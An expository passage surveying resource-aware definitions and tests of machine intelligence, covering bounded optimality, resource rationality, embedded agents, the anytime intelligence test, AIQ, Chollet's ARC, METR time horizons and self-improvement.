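The table saves work from the eleventh task on. A always earns 0.5 per unit, and B with the table overtakes A at the 113th task.

Sunehag measures preparation by acquisition depth. This is the least work needed to put a system into a state with a required capability, when the task input is not much longer than the shortest description of such a state. A language model's capabilities can therefore have a high acquisition depth even if each answer takes little work after training. Acquisition depth also depends on the starting state, because a model already trained for one purpose may need far less work to learn a related skill than an untrained one.

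Keeping stored information also uses resources. In one of Sunehag's examples, a component saves one unit of work only on tasks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. After 1,000 tasks it has saved 10 units. If keeping it takes 0.02 units per task, that adds up to 20 units by then, even without counting the work of building it.

The amount of information a system stores is a poor measure of the work needed to produce it. Sunehag illustrates this with a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At each step, a cell becomes 1 if it differs from its right-hand neighbour and 0 if the two are the same. Finding one cell's value after 1,024 steps by direct simulation takes 524,800 cell updates. But when the number of steps T is a power of two, the value depends only on the starting values of that cell and the cell T places to its right, because the influence of the cells in between cancels out. A short program can therefore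 move along 1,024 cells and compare two starting values. The program needs almost no memory, but someone first had to discover the shortcut and prove that it always works.

### One number or a partial order

Reducing the curves to a single number loses information. B's ratio of 0.09 is the same as that of an agent that earns 0.009 using 0.1 units, but only B would be useful for a task that requires a reward of 0.9. A's score at a budget of 1 unit does not show that A has reached its limit, or that B would overtake it with more time.

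Scoring agents with a single number also requires exchange rates between resources. Suppose one agent needs 1 second and 8 gigabytes of memory, and another needs 8 seconds and 1 gigabyte for the same reward. To tell which has the higher ratio of reward to resources, we have to decide how many gigabytes count as much as a second. Goertzel suggests that one could instead compare agents on reward, time, memory and energy separately. He doubts that any single number captures intelligence in general, and regards skill at achieving goals as one aspect of it, along with others such as joy, growth and choice.

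The choice of which resource to count can change how agents rank. Sunehag cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, based on curves published by OpenAI, that four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same score on the SEC-Bench Pro benchmark, and that sixteen needed about twice as many as four. Agents that work in parallel can still finish sooner, so a group could rank above a single agent on clock time and below it on tokens.

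One objection to a partial order is that it leaves many pairs of systems unranked. It ranks no two of A, B and C over all budgets, and adding tasks leaves even more pairs unranked, because one system has to dominate the other on every task. If two systems are equally likely to be ahead on each of ten unrelated tasks, the chance that either one is ahead on all ten is 1 in 512.

When the comparison covers all computable environments, the partial order becomes almost empty. If two programs ever behave differently, one environment rewards only the first program's choices and another rewards only the second's, so each program beats the other somewhere, however much computation we allow. Leike and Hutter's proof about Pareto optimality uses environments like these. Grasp dominance could therefore rank only programs that behave identically but use different amounts of computation.

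A partial order is therefore useful only for a limited set of tasks, but within that set an unranked pair can be informative. Because A and B are unranked, a buyer needs to find out whether the budget will be above or below 10 units. Once the budget is known, the curves show which agent ranks higher. A buyer who expects several budgets can weight them and calculate an average, as in Schaul and colleagues' doubling scheme, and can later change the weights without testing the agents again. Someone who has only the average cannot recover the curves from it. But Sunehag's definitions include no weights, so they do not determine whether A or B is more intelligent overall.

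## Finding the best program for a given machine

A buyer who already owns a computer doesn't need to know how agents perform at every work budget, only which program is best on that computer. Russell and Subramanian turned this question into a definition in 1995. They fix a machine M and a set E of environments, each with a probability, and call a program bounded-optimal if no other program that M can run has a higher expected value:

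l_opt = the program l in L_M for which V(l, M, E) is greatest

L_M is the finite set of programs that M can run. V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of everything that happens in the environment when l runs on M, and the designer chooses the utility function.

Older standards of rationality don't take the machine into account. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, which no real machine can do outside trivial environments, because the world changes while it calculates. A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the action that would have been right when it started. The chess program that searches every line and loses on time is calculatively rational. Bounded optimality is always attainable, because L_M is finite. It also compares programs by the utility they actually produce, whereas Hutter's theorem about AIXItl compares only provable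 claims.

### Sorting mail against the clock

Russell and Subramanian constructed bounded-optimal programs for a machine that sorts letters. The machine scans an address, and the program has to choose a bin before the next letter arrives, which happens after an unpredictable interval. The program is a sequence of rules, each with a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward for following the rule's recommendation. When the next letter arrives, a signal interrupts the program, and the machine follows the highest-quality rule that has finished.

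A small example has three rules: a quick one (2 seconds, quality 0.2), a medium one (5 seconds, 0.5) and a slow one (7 seconds, 0.7). With a known deadline, the best program is a single rule. If the deadline is 6 seconds, the medium rule is best. A single rule is also best if there is no deadline but each second subtracts a fixed amount from the score. At 0.05 per second, the slow rule is best, with a score of 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35.

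An unknown deadline can make a sequence better than any single rule. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. The quick rule followed by the medium one offers a quality of 0.2 from second 2 to second 7, and 0.5 from then on, so its value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The last column shows what would happen if the quick rule took only one second:

| Program | Value | Value with a one-second quick rule |
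|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Medium | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.21 | 0.28 |

With the original rules, the sequence does only as well as the medium rule, because the value gained from the early answer exactly equals the value lost to the delay. If the quick rule were faster, the sequence would do better than the medium rule.

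At least one best sequence runs its rules in order of increasing quality, so only sequences in that order need to be considered. With 40 rules, that still leaves 2^40 sequences, about a trillion. Russell and Subramanian's method instead fills in a table with the best value for each combination of last rule and finishing time. For 40 rules that take 1 to 40 seconds, this requires on the order of 1.3 million steps.

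Russell and Subramanian tested the method in a simulation with 40 neural networks of this kind. They assumed that a network's accuracy rises with its running time t as 1 − e^(−0.9t), which gives 59% after one second and 99% after five. The sorter worked best at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the optimal sequence performed about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware, and the advantage grew as the intervals between letters became more irregular. But the program is optimal only among sequences of these rules, and they expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve in larger sets of programs.

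### Matching the best program on a faster machine

Computer scientists usually ignore constant factors when they compare algorithms, and Russell and Subramanian do the same in a weaker definition. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n above n₀:

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

Here n measures the complexity of an environment, V* is a program's value in its worst environment of complexity n, and kM is the machine M made k times faster. A version for memory gives the machine k times as much space instead. The definition uses a faster machine rather than giving the program k times as long to run, because these programs determine when they stop.

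This weaker standard makes it possible to build one program that works for any deadline. The construction resembles the doubling phases of Levin search:

1. Choose a time ε shorter than the running time of any program that does something.
2. For each of the deadlines ε, 2ε, 4ε, 8ε and so on, find a program that is best for that known deadline.
3. Run these programs one after another, and keep the best answer so far.

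The combined program needs a machine at most four times as fast to match any rival at every moment. Suppose an interruption comes at time t. The next deadline on the list is less than 2t. Running the programs for that deadline and all the earlier ones takes less than twice as long as the deadline, so less than 4t in total. On a machine four times as fast, they all finish by time t, and the last one is at least as good as anything a rival could have finished by then. If the component programs are only asymptotically optimal, the factor 4 is multiplied by the largest of their constants.

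For the three original rules and ε = 1 second, the list starts with a program that does nothing, followed by the quick rule, the quick rule again and the slow rule. The table compares this universal program with the best sequence for a deadline that is equally likely to fall at any moment within ten seconds:

| Program | Value on M | Value on a machine four times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Universal program | 0.16 | 0.55 |
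| Best program for that machine | 0.25 | 0.58 |

On each machine, the universal program does worse than the best program for that machine, but on the faster machine it achieves more than twice the best value possible on M. It also needs to know when to stop. If there is a deadline, a signal at that time is enough. If the value instead falls at a fixed rate over time, someone has to tell the program what quality to stop at.

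The definition sets no upper limit on k. A program could qualify even if it were slower than its best rival by a factor of 2.5 × 10^30, as Levin search can be. Russell and Subramanian would accept an asymptotically optimal program "unless k were enormous", which leaves it to judgement how large k may be.

### Deciding how long to decide

An agent could instead try to choose each of its computations rationally. In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good proposed maximising expected utility while accounting for the time and other resources that deliberation uses. Russell and Subramanian interpret this as a rule for single decisions, under which the agent should carry out the sequence of computations that leads to the best result.

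Choosing that sequence can be harder than the original decision. Suppose a chess program has time to examine ten positions and has 30 candidates each time. There are then 30^10 possible sequences, or about 590 trillion, and comparing them would take far longer than examining ten positions. The program could put a time limit on the comparison, but choosing the limit would also take time. Each attempt to decide rationally how long to deliberate creates another decision of the same kind.

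Bounded optimality avoids this regress by comparing whole programs before any decision comes up. The best program may divide its time by a crude rule, such as searching one move ahead, then two, and so on until time runs out. It can use the rule without calculating whether the rule suits each position, as long as it does better on average than the other programs that fit on the machine.

The designer finds the program, and the definition does not count that work. The mail sorter's table, for example, is complete before the first letter arrives. If we treat the designer as part of the system, the regress returns, because the designer has to decide how long to look for a better program. The choice of environments also matters. If E contains only one chess position, the best program stores the right move and plays it at once. The definition favours programs that deliberate only when E is too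 varied for the machine's memory to hold all the answers.

Comparing programs instead of actions can also change what counts as good play. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If players with unlimited computation play a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium is to defect throughout. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman that a largely cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a simple machine whose number of internal states grows less than exponentially with the number of rounds.

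### Resource rationality

*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) applies the same idea to the study of human thought, replacing the machine with a brain B and the programs with the minds that B could support. The resource-rational mind is the one with the highest expected utility over a whole life. The formula has no explicit penalty for thinking, but slow thinking still lowers expected utility because the world changes while the mind deliberates.

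Optimising over a lifetime is impractical, so Lieder and Griffiths divide life into episodes and define the best heuristic for a single decision:

h* = the heuristic h in H_B for which E[u(result)] − E[cost(t_h, ρ, λ)] is greatest

H_B is the set of heuristics that the brain can carry out. The cost term depends on the heuristic's running time t_h, the mental resources ρ it occupies, and λ, the value per unit of time that a unit of those resources would have had elsewhere. Scores that penalize an agent for computation need someone to set the size of the penalty. Here the penalty represents the utility a person loses in later episodes, so in principle the rest of the person's life determines its size.

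In one example, a person who wants to win at least $5 chooses among seven gambles. The person takes the second one without looking at the others, because all its payoffs are between $5.50 and $9.75. Suppose this takes 5 seconds and wins an average of $7, while comparing all seven gambles takes 60 seconds and wins an average of $8. The quick heuristic is then better if each second saved is worth more than about 1.8 cents.

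Lieder and Griffiths answer the regress by saying that people rarely solve this optimisation problem themselves. Evolution, learning and cognitive development have already solved it for most decisions, leaving people with simple rules they can apply at once. But these processes are limited too, and Lieder and Griffiths concede that a mind may need heuristics for choosing heuristics, so they don't expect people's heuristics to be perfectly resource-rational.

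The evidence so far is mixed. Lieder and Griffiths review models of this kind that explain many apparent biases, but they also report that people judging which way most of a group of dots is moving collect more evidence than would maximise their rewards. Their method allows researchers to revise the assumed mental limits when a model's predictions fail, so a good fit may partly reflect the choice of limits, unless other evidence supports them. They call resource rationality a methodological device and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

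Another way to help a limited mind is to change its task. In *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting*, Singhi, Mohnert and colleagues (2023) simulated agents that manage a farm but plan only one step ahead. One variable, crowding, grows exponentially unless the agent brings it close to zero. A computer search found that the most useful subgoal included removing the crowding first. This subgoal raised the agents' average score from 0.069 to 0.696, though they still planned only one step ahead. Singhi and colleagues report that it also helped human participants.

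### When the world runs the program

In Russell and Subramanian's model, the machine is separate from the environment. A slow program can miss a deadline, but nothing in the environment can damage the machine's memory, switch it off or install a faster processor. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes this separation in stages.

Orseau and Ring begin by combining bounded optimality with the Legg–Hutter measure. The agent has a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of computation steps per cycle. In each cycle it outputs an action and the program it will run next, so it can modify itself, but the environment cannot modify it. Orseau and Ring then store the agent's code and memory in the environment, which can rewrite both, while an outside device still runs the code. At this stage, no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the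 long run, because for each agent there is an environment that gives no reward to an agent with that code and rewards all others.

Finally, they remove the outside device. The environment itself computes the agent, as it computes everything else. If h is the sequence of the agent's states so far, starting with its initial program, then the value of h is:

V(h) = Σ ρ(s | h) · [γ_t · u(hs) + V(hs)], summed over every possible next state s

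Here hs is h followed by s, u is a utility between 0 and 1, and γ_t is the weight of step t. The function ρ gives the probability of each next state in the assumed world. The best agent is the initial program of at most l bits with the highest value.

AIXI picks the best action in every cycle, but in this formula the only choice is which initial program to start with. After the first step, the laws of the agent's world determine what it does. The limit l is necessary because the best initial program might otherwise be infinitely long. It corresponds to the number of bits the programmers are prepared to write, and the agent can grow beyond it later.

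Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a square block of cells containing a pattern they call its heart. Utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Small moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart.

Suppose that a world lasts 1,000 steps, that a glider will reach the heart at step 100, and that there are three possible initial programs. The quick program takes 50 steps to find an escape that works 80% of the time. The careful one finds a perfect escape, but needs 300 steps. The third stores the escape in advance, but its memory occupies so many cells that the glider destroys it first in half of all cases. The expected survival times are:

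| Program | Glider arrives at step 100 | Glider arrives at step 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 820 | 880 |
| Careful | 100 | 1,000 |
| Stored escape | 550 | 700 |

The careful program loses 900 steps in the first world because it thinks too slowly, and the third program loses 450 because its memory is easy to hit. The formula has no penalty term for time, memory or damage, so nobody has to decide how many cells of memory equal one step of computation. An agent might gain by rebuilding the cells that compute it so that they run faster. Orseau and Ring say AIXI and AIXItl can neither predict nor control this effect.

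The ranking depends on the assumed world, ρ. The quick program is better than the careful one if ρ gives the early glider a probability above 1/7, and worse if the probability is below 1/7. The designer has to supply ρ, and Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight" into it. They suggest a broad mixture of possible worlds, adjusted with whatever people know about the real one. Their definition ranks initial programs for a single ρ, so it does not give an agent a level of intelligence that holds across different assumptions about the world.

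The agent's boundary also becomes unclear. The heart may drift away from the cells where it started, and the agent's code may spread through its surroundings. Orseau and Ring ask which part of the computation is the agent, and what it means for the agent to die. They concede that, for specialised AI, their framework may be a step back from Russell's, because it makes an agent's actions harder to reason about.

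A program that reasons about its own successors can also put off an important task forever. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on self-modifying agents that treat their future versions as ordinary parts of the environment. In one model based on formal logic, simple approaches allow such an agent to make this mistake. Orseau and Ring's formula would give that agent a low value if utility depended on the task, but it provides no method for designing an agent that avoids the mistake.

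### Agents that predict themselves

Later work on embedded agents has focused on their beliefs about themselves. AIXI predicts its percepts but treats its own actions as free choices made from outside the world. One repair is to have it predict its actions too. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a version that does this in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, as part of an attempt to prove where AIXI fails as a model of an embedded agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains one problem with this repair. The agent considers only universes (each an agent together with its environment) that some program can approximate from below. Its own behaviour can be too hard to compute for any program to do this, so the universe it lives in may not be among its hypotheses.

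*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* solves this with an oracle, an idealised device like the one Kim and Lee use for AIQI. The oracle lets an agent consider universes that contain itself and others like it, and lets two such agents predict each other without an endless chain of predictions about predictions. The agent gives more weight to simpler universes, and a universe in which two agents share much of their code is simpler than one in which they differ. An agent's own actions are therefore evidence about what similar agents will do.

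This can change an agent's choice in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. AIXI would defect in a single round, since its action does not affect the other player's. But suppose an agent expects the other player to make the same choice as itself with probability q. Its expected payoff is 3q if it cooperates and q + 5(1 − q) if it defects, so it cooperates if q is above 5/7, or about 71%. Against an exact copy, q is 1, so it cooperates. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence of another player's in this way.

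The theory does not limit the agent's computation the way bounded optimality does. It limits how many times its agents can query the oracle for each action, and the limit depends on how far ahead they plan, how precisely they calculate and how many actions and percepts there are. But the theory guarantees only that this limit is finite, and queries do not reduce the agent's reward. The main convergence theorem also requires the agents to plan ever further ahead and with ever greater precision. For any fixed planning depth, there is a reference machine and an environment in which the agent never learns to respond optimally to its own beliefs. The theory also does not model changes that the agent or the environment makes to the agent's policy, so it does not cover the damage and self-modification in Orseau and Ring's model.

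## Turning the definitions into tests

Υ covers infinitely many environments, some of which never end, and uses weights that no program can calculate. To test a real system, researchers have to pick a finite sample of environments, stop each one after a finite time, and replace K with something computable. Each choice sets a limit, and researchers have made these choices in very different ways.

### The anytime intelligence test

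In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) proposed a test for any system, such as a chimpanzee, a person or a program, whatever its ability or speed. They called it an anytime test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still get an estimate of the system's intelligence, which improves the longer the test runs.

They did not want to sample environments with the weights in Υ. By their estimate, the 16 or so environments with a complexity of at most 4 bits would get about 95% of the weight. Many environments are also useless for telling agents apart, such as one that always gives the same reward. They therefore admit an environment only if it meets two conditions:

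- It is reward-sensitive, meaning that whatever the agent has done so far, it can still change its total reward within a fixed number of actions.
- It is balanced, meaning that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and an agent that acts at random can expect a total of 0 in the long run.

Checkers is not reward-sensitive, because some positions are lost whatever the player does. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest fixing this by giving more points for a loss after 45 moves than after 25. The first condition also excludes the "hell" in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, where the reward is zero forever after one deviation. It still allows a world where the agent can choose only between slightly different low rewards, unless the examiner also sets a minimum difference.

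For complexity, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe adapt Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. An environment may run forever, so they count only its slowest response in the first n cycles:

Ktmax(μ, n) = min { length(p) + log₂(steps p needs for its slowest percept) }, over all programs p for μ

A 20-bit program that never takes more than 1,024 steps to respond has a total of 30. If even one response takes a million steps, the total rises to about 40. The cut-off at n is necessary because some environments keep getting slower, such as one whose reward in cycle i depends on whether i is prime.

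Ktmax ensures that the agent rarely has to wait for the environment, but it does not measure how hard the environment is. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that Go has very simple rules, and that learning the rules of a game is different from playing it well. The test therefore adjusts to the agent's results as it goes along:

1. It starts at complexity level 1, with a session of one microsecond.
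2. It picks an unused environment with a complexity at most one bit below the current level. If there is none, it raises the level by 1 and tries again.
3. The agent plays until the session ends, and the test records its average reward.
4. The test multiplies the level by 1 + reward/2, so a reward of 0.4 raises it by 20% and a reward of −0.4 lowers it by 20%.
5. It makes the next session half as long again and returns to step 2.

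The final score is the mean of the recorded rewards. An agent that fails on purpose after each success, to stay among easy environments, gets a low score. After a perfect reward of 1, it needs a reward of −2/3 to return to its old level, and the two rewards average only 1/6.

### What a slow agent can score

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted speed to affect the score without favouring agents that act fast and almost at random. They therefore average the rewards in each session instead of adding them up. But an average invites another trick, which is to act at random until the average happens to be positive and then stop. To discourage this, they count only the earliest rewards:

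rewards counted = number of actions × (time of the last action / length of the session), rounded down

If an agent takes 20 actions in the first 15 seconds of a one-minute session and then stops, only the first five rewards count. If it makes one lucky move in the first second and then stops, its reward doesn't count and it scores 0.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe claim only to minimise the problem, and an agent that knows the length of the session can still exploit the rule. Suppose that every random action earns 1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent acts once at the start. If it earns 1, it acts once more exactly halfway through the session and then stops. The rule multiplies the two actions by one half, which gives one, so only the first reward counts and the agent gets a perfect score. If the first reward is −1, the agent keeps acting at random to the end and scores about 0. It averages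 about 0.5 without having learned anything about the environment. Each session is 1.5 times as long as the one before, so an agent could work out the length in advance.

Speed also matters because the sessions start out so short. The table shows the highest possible score for a person who needs one second for each action, and who therefore gets 0 in every session shorter than that:

| Sessions completed | Length of the last session | Total time | Highest possible score |
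|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.2 milliseconds | 6.6 milliseconds | 0 |
| 35 | 0.97 seconds | 2.9 seconds | 0 |
| 50 | 7 minutes | 21 minutes | 0.30 |
| 60 | 6.8 hours | 20 hours | 0.42 |

A program that acts within a microsecond could score up to 1 over the same sessions. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe correctly say that speed matters less the longer the test lasts, but its importance falls extremely slowly, because the final score weights every session equally and each session lasts 1.5 times as long as the one before. For the person's highest possible score to reach 0.9, the test would need 350 sessions and about 10^48 years. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe allow the examiner to start with longer sessions for people, but they also objected to setting up a test differently for each kind of subject, because the results would not be comparable.

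Schaul and colleagues suggest an alternative that needs no fixed schedule of session lengths. They prefer environments that keep running while the agent decides, and treat an agent that is still thinking as having passed its turn. How much slow thinking hurts the agent then depends on the task, since a pass might be harmless in one game but lose the agent another.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also describe a version of their test that measures sessions in interaction cycles instead of physical time. Agents with the same policy get the same score on this version, whatever their speeds. They recommend giving an unknown agent the timed version first and then the untimed one. A low score followed by a high one would indicate that the agent is intelligent but slow. Using both tests therefore separates the quality of an agent's policy from its speed, which counts towards intelligence in Kurzweil's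 definition but not in Legg and Hutter's. The untimed version can take a very long time with a slow agent.

### People against Q-learning

A year later, in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified version of the test to a program and to 20 PhD students and staff from a university department. This version left out speed and did not adapt to the player. The program used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of the reward to expect from each action in each situation.

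The player moves between cells. The smallest environment has three cells and the largest has nine. Two figures called Good and Evil repeat a fixed sequence of moves and leave positive and negative rewards in the cells they visit. The player can see every cell but has to find out which figure is which. Each player went through seven environments, with 20 moves in the smallest and 80 in the largest. The total of 350 moves was meant to take a person about 20 minutes.

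| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between reward and complexity | −0.257 | −0.444 |

The difference between the means was not statistically significant. Both kinds of player did worse in more complex environments. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues estimated an environment's complexity by compressing the sequence of moves that Good and Evil followed.

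Insa-Cabrera and colleagues do not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they took the result as a sign that the test was probably not general enough, rather than that Q-learning was as intelligent as the people. They list several simplifications, most of which favoured the program. For example, Good and Evil never reacted to the player. A larger sample or harder environments might have changed the result, but the researchers doubted that people would do better at longer tests of this kind, since people already found some of the patterns very difficult. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, suspected that the environments consisted of simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people.

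The comparison also left out the program's preparation. The people had only a page of instructions, while Insa-Cabrera and colleagues chose the program's two settings by trying 400 combinations for 1,000 sessions each, in episodes of 10,000 steps. If each session was one episode, the trials totaled four billion steps in similar environments, compared with 350 in the test itself.

The same researchers continued the project in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012), which starts from the claim that almost no existing test both rests on a mathematical theory and applies to every kind of system. The anYnt project's *Anytime Universal Intelligence* page also lists a 2012 paper on competition and cooperation between agents.

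### Estimating Υ from random programs

Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original formula with their estimate, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They generate programs at random, run each one as an environment, and average the agent's rewards. Every additional bit halves the chance of generating a particular program, so short programs come up more often and the average needs no further weights. This saves a great deal of computation because they don't have to calculate the complexity of each environment. In an earlier test by Hernández-Orallo and a colleague, finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program had required running more than two trillion programs.

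The reference machine runs BF, a programming language with eight instructions for moving along a tape, changing the current symbol, reading, writing and looping. Legg and Veness added a ninth that writes a random symbol. In each cycle, the program reads the agent's actions and writes a reward followed by an observation. Legg and Veness scale the rewards to lie between −100 and 100. One bit of each program determines whether all its rewards change sign, so an agent that acts at random has an expected AIQ of 0.

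AIQ discards any program that takes more than 1,000 computation steps in a cycle. About 90% of programs stay within this limit. Kt would rate a program that takes 1,000 steps as about 10 bits more complex than an equally long one that takes a single step. AIQ gives both the same weight, but gives none to a program that takes 1,001 steps. Raising the limit had no measurable effect on the results.

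Legg and Veness tested six agents, mostly on 10,000 programs each:

- Random chooses every action at random.
- Freq usually takes the action with the best average reward so far and ignores its observations.
- Q(0) is the simplest form of Q-learning.
- Q(λ) also gives credit to actions further back in the history.
- HLQ(λ) is similar but adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI is the Monte Carlo approximation of AIXI.

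In episodes of 100,000 cycles, Random scored 0 and the others ranked in the order of this list, with MC-AIXI first. All the learning agents scored lower in shorter episodes, which limited them to fewer interaction cycles. MC-AIXI also lost first place because its complex model of the world took longer to learn, while the other learning agents stayed in the same order.

AIQ does not limit the agent's own computation or lower its score for using more. MC-AIXI needed so much more computation than the other agents that Legg and Veness tested it on fewer programs. They also varied how many possible futures it samples before each action, and its score rose consistently as it sampled more. The result is a rough version of the curves that Sunehag later defined, with search effort in place of total work. Letting MC-AIXI's model look further back in the history seemed to stop helping at a depth of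 about eight, but the measurements were too noisy to be sure.

The choice of reference machine mattered less than critics of Υ had feared, at least for small changes. Legg and Veness got qualitatively the same results when they changed the number of symbols on the tape or swapped the order of reward and observation. BF was also the first machine they tried, which gave them some hope that it was not a special case. However, these variants are all close relatives of BF, and the agents were ordinary learning programs not designed to exploit it.

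### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

Legg and Veness also tried many settings for each agent and reported the best ones. François Chollet objects to comparisons that ignore this kind of preparation, because developers can "buy" skill with enough practice or built-in knowledge. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For each task, his formula is, in words:

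value of the task × skill reached × generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

The score is the average over all tasks that the system can learn and that have some value. For each task, the formula also averages over the possible courses of training, and a course that does not lead to the required skill contributes nothing. Three of the terms refer to the shortest program that solves the task:

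- Prior knowledge is the share of that program's information that the system contains before training.
- Experience is the amount of relevant new information that the system receives in training, divided by the program's complexity. If the system fails to absorb something and receives it again, it counts again.
- Generalization difficulty is the share of the program that would still be missing if someone had both the untrained system and the shortest program that is perfect on the training examples.

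Suppose the shortest solution is 100 bits long. The untrained system contains 20 of these bits, and the shortest program that fits the training examples would supply another 30. Prior knowledge is then 0.2 and generalization difficulty is 0.5. A fast learner absorbs the remaining 80 bits the first time it receives them, so its experience is 0.8. A slow learner needs to receive everything twice, so its experience is 1.6. If value and skill are both 1, the scores are:

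Fast learner: 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.50

Slow learner: 0.5 / (0.2 + 1.6) ≈ 0.28

A program that already contains the whole solution scores 0, however well it performs, because its generalization difficulty is 0. Under Υ, by contrast, a chess program gets the same credit for a stored move as for one it works out.

Like Υ, the formula leaves out computation, since it measures information in bits of description. If the fast learner needed a thousand years to absorb its 80 bits and the slow learner needed a second, their scores would still be 0.50 and 0.28. Chollet left out computation on purpose because he thought information efficiency was the most useful research target at the time. He lists efficiency with computation, time and energy, and avoiding risk, as possible additions. He separates the computation needed to learn a skill from the computation needed to use it, much as Sunehag separates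 building an endgame table from consulting it.

Nobody can calculate Chollet's score exactly, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity. He therefore built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a benchmark based on the same principles. Each task shows an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. It then has three attempts to apply the rule to a new grid and produce exactly the right result.

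ARC limits experience by providing only these few examples and keeping 200 of its 1,000 tasks private so that developers cannot prepare for them. To control for prior knowledge, Chollet lists what the tasks assume, such as that objects persist, things can be counted, and shapes can be rotated. A solver is unlikely to succeed by guessing, since even a three-by-three grid in ten colours has a billion possible fillings. But it could generate a billion candidate rules, check each one against the examples, and use its first attempt only after finding one that fits. The score is the share of tasks solved, so it would not show how much computation this took.

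### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around a model

ARC-AGI-3, a successor released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with interactive environments. The score depends on how many actions a system takes, so a system that finds the solution by trying everything does worse than one that understands the environment after a few moves. Each action is an interaction cycle, so counting actions does not limit how much a system computes between them.

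The result also depends on what counts as the system being tested. A language model takes such a test inside a harness, a controller that passes observations to the model and actions back to the environment. If the harness also stores earlier moves and adds them to the model's input before each action, the score may rise even though the model is the same. The higher score is then a result of the model and the harness together.

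### Time horizons measure the task

Another widely cited measure is the time horizon, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated most recently with the set of tasks it described in *Time Horizon 1.1* in January 2026. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It does not limit how long the model itself can take. A model with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes or run for two days.

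The hours therefore describe the task, and human working time serves as the scale of difficulty, as K or Ktmax does in the other tests. Its advantages are that people can measure it directly and that a problem with a short description but a long solution counts as long. The time horizon is unrelated to the horizon in discounting, which is the number of interaction cycles whose rewards count. It also does not show how much computation a model used, so two models with a four-hour horizon could differ a thousandfold in the computation they needed for the same tasks.

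## What recursive self-improvement means once resources are counted

All of these tests measure a system as it is when the test begins. Recursive self-improvement concerns a series of systems, each of which helps make a successor that is better at making further improvements. In 1965, I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with distinguishing between getting better at a task and expanding the capacity to improve. A chess program that learns to win more games may be no better than before at improving itself.

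### One program, one score

Υ does not register either change while the program is running. This follows from the definition of a policy, even if the program rewrites its own code:

1. At the start, the machine is in a fixed state, which includes the program's code and its working memory.
2. In each cycle, the machine runs until it outputs an action, and then receives a percept. Its next state, including any rewritten code, depends only on its current state and the percept.
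3. The state after any number of cycles therefore depends only on the starting state and the history.
4. The next action depends only on that state, so it is a function of the history. The program computes a single policy.
5. Υ gives each policy one number.

If the program makes random choices, the same steps give a probability for each action, and these probabilities still make up one policy. The score already includes the effects of every later rewrite. AIXI, for example, has the highest possible Υ from its first cycle, although it learns throughout its life.

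In the version of the Two Coins Game where the payment halves each round, a program could guess 1 for three rounds, then overwrite its rule with "guess 2" if at least two of those rounds showed two heads, and otherwise keep guessing 1. With coins that land heads 80% of the time, its value is about 0.35. A program that made the same guesses with an ordinary if-statement, without ever changing its code, would have the same value.

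The argument assumes that nothing outside the program rewrites it and that the environment waits for each action, however long the program takes. If a programmer installs a patch after cycle 100, later actions depend on the patch as well as on the history. If the environment doesn't wait, the score depends on both the program and the machine, as in Russell and Subramanian's definition, but it still stays fixed as long as the machine doesn't change.

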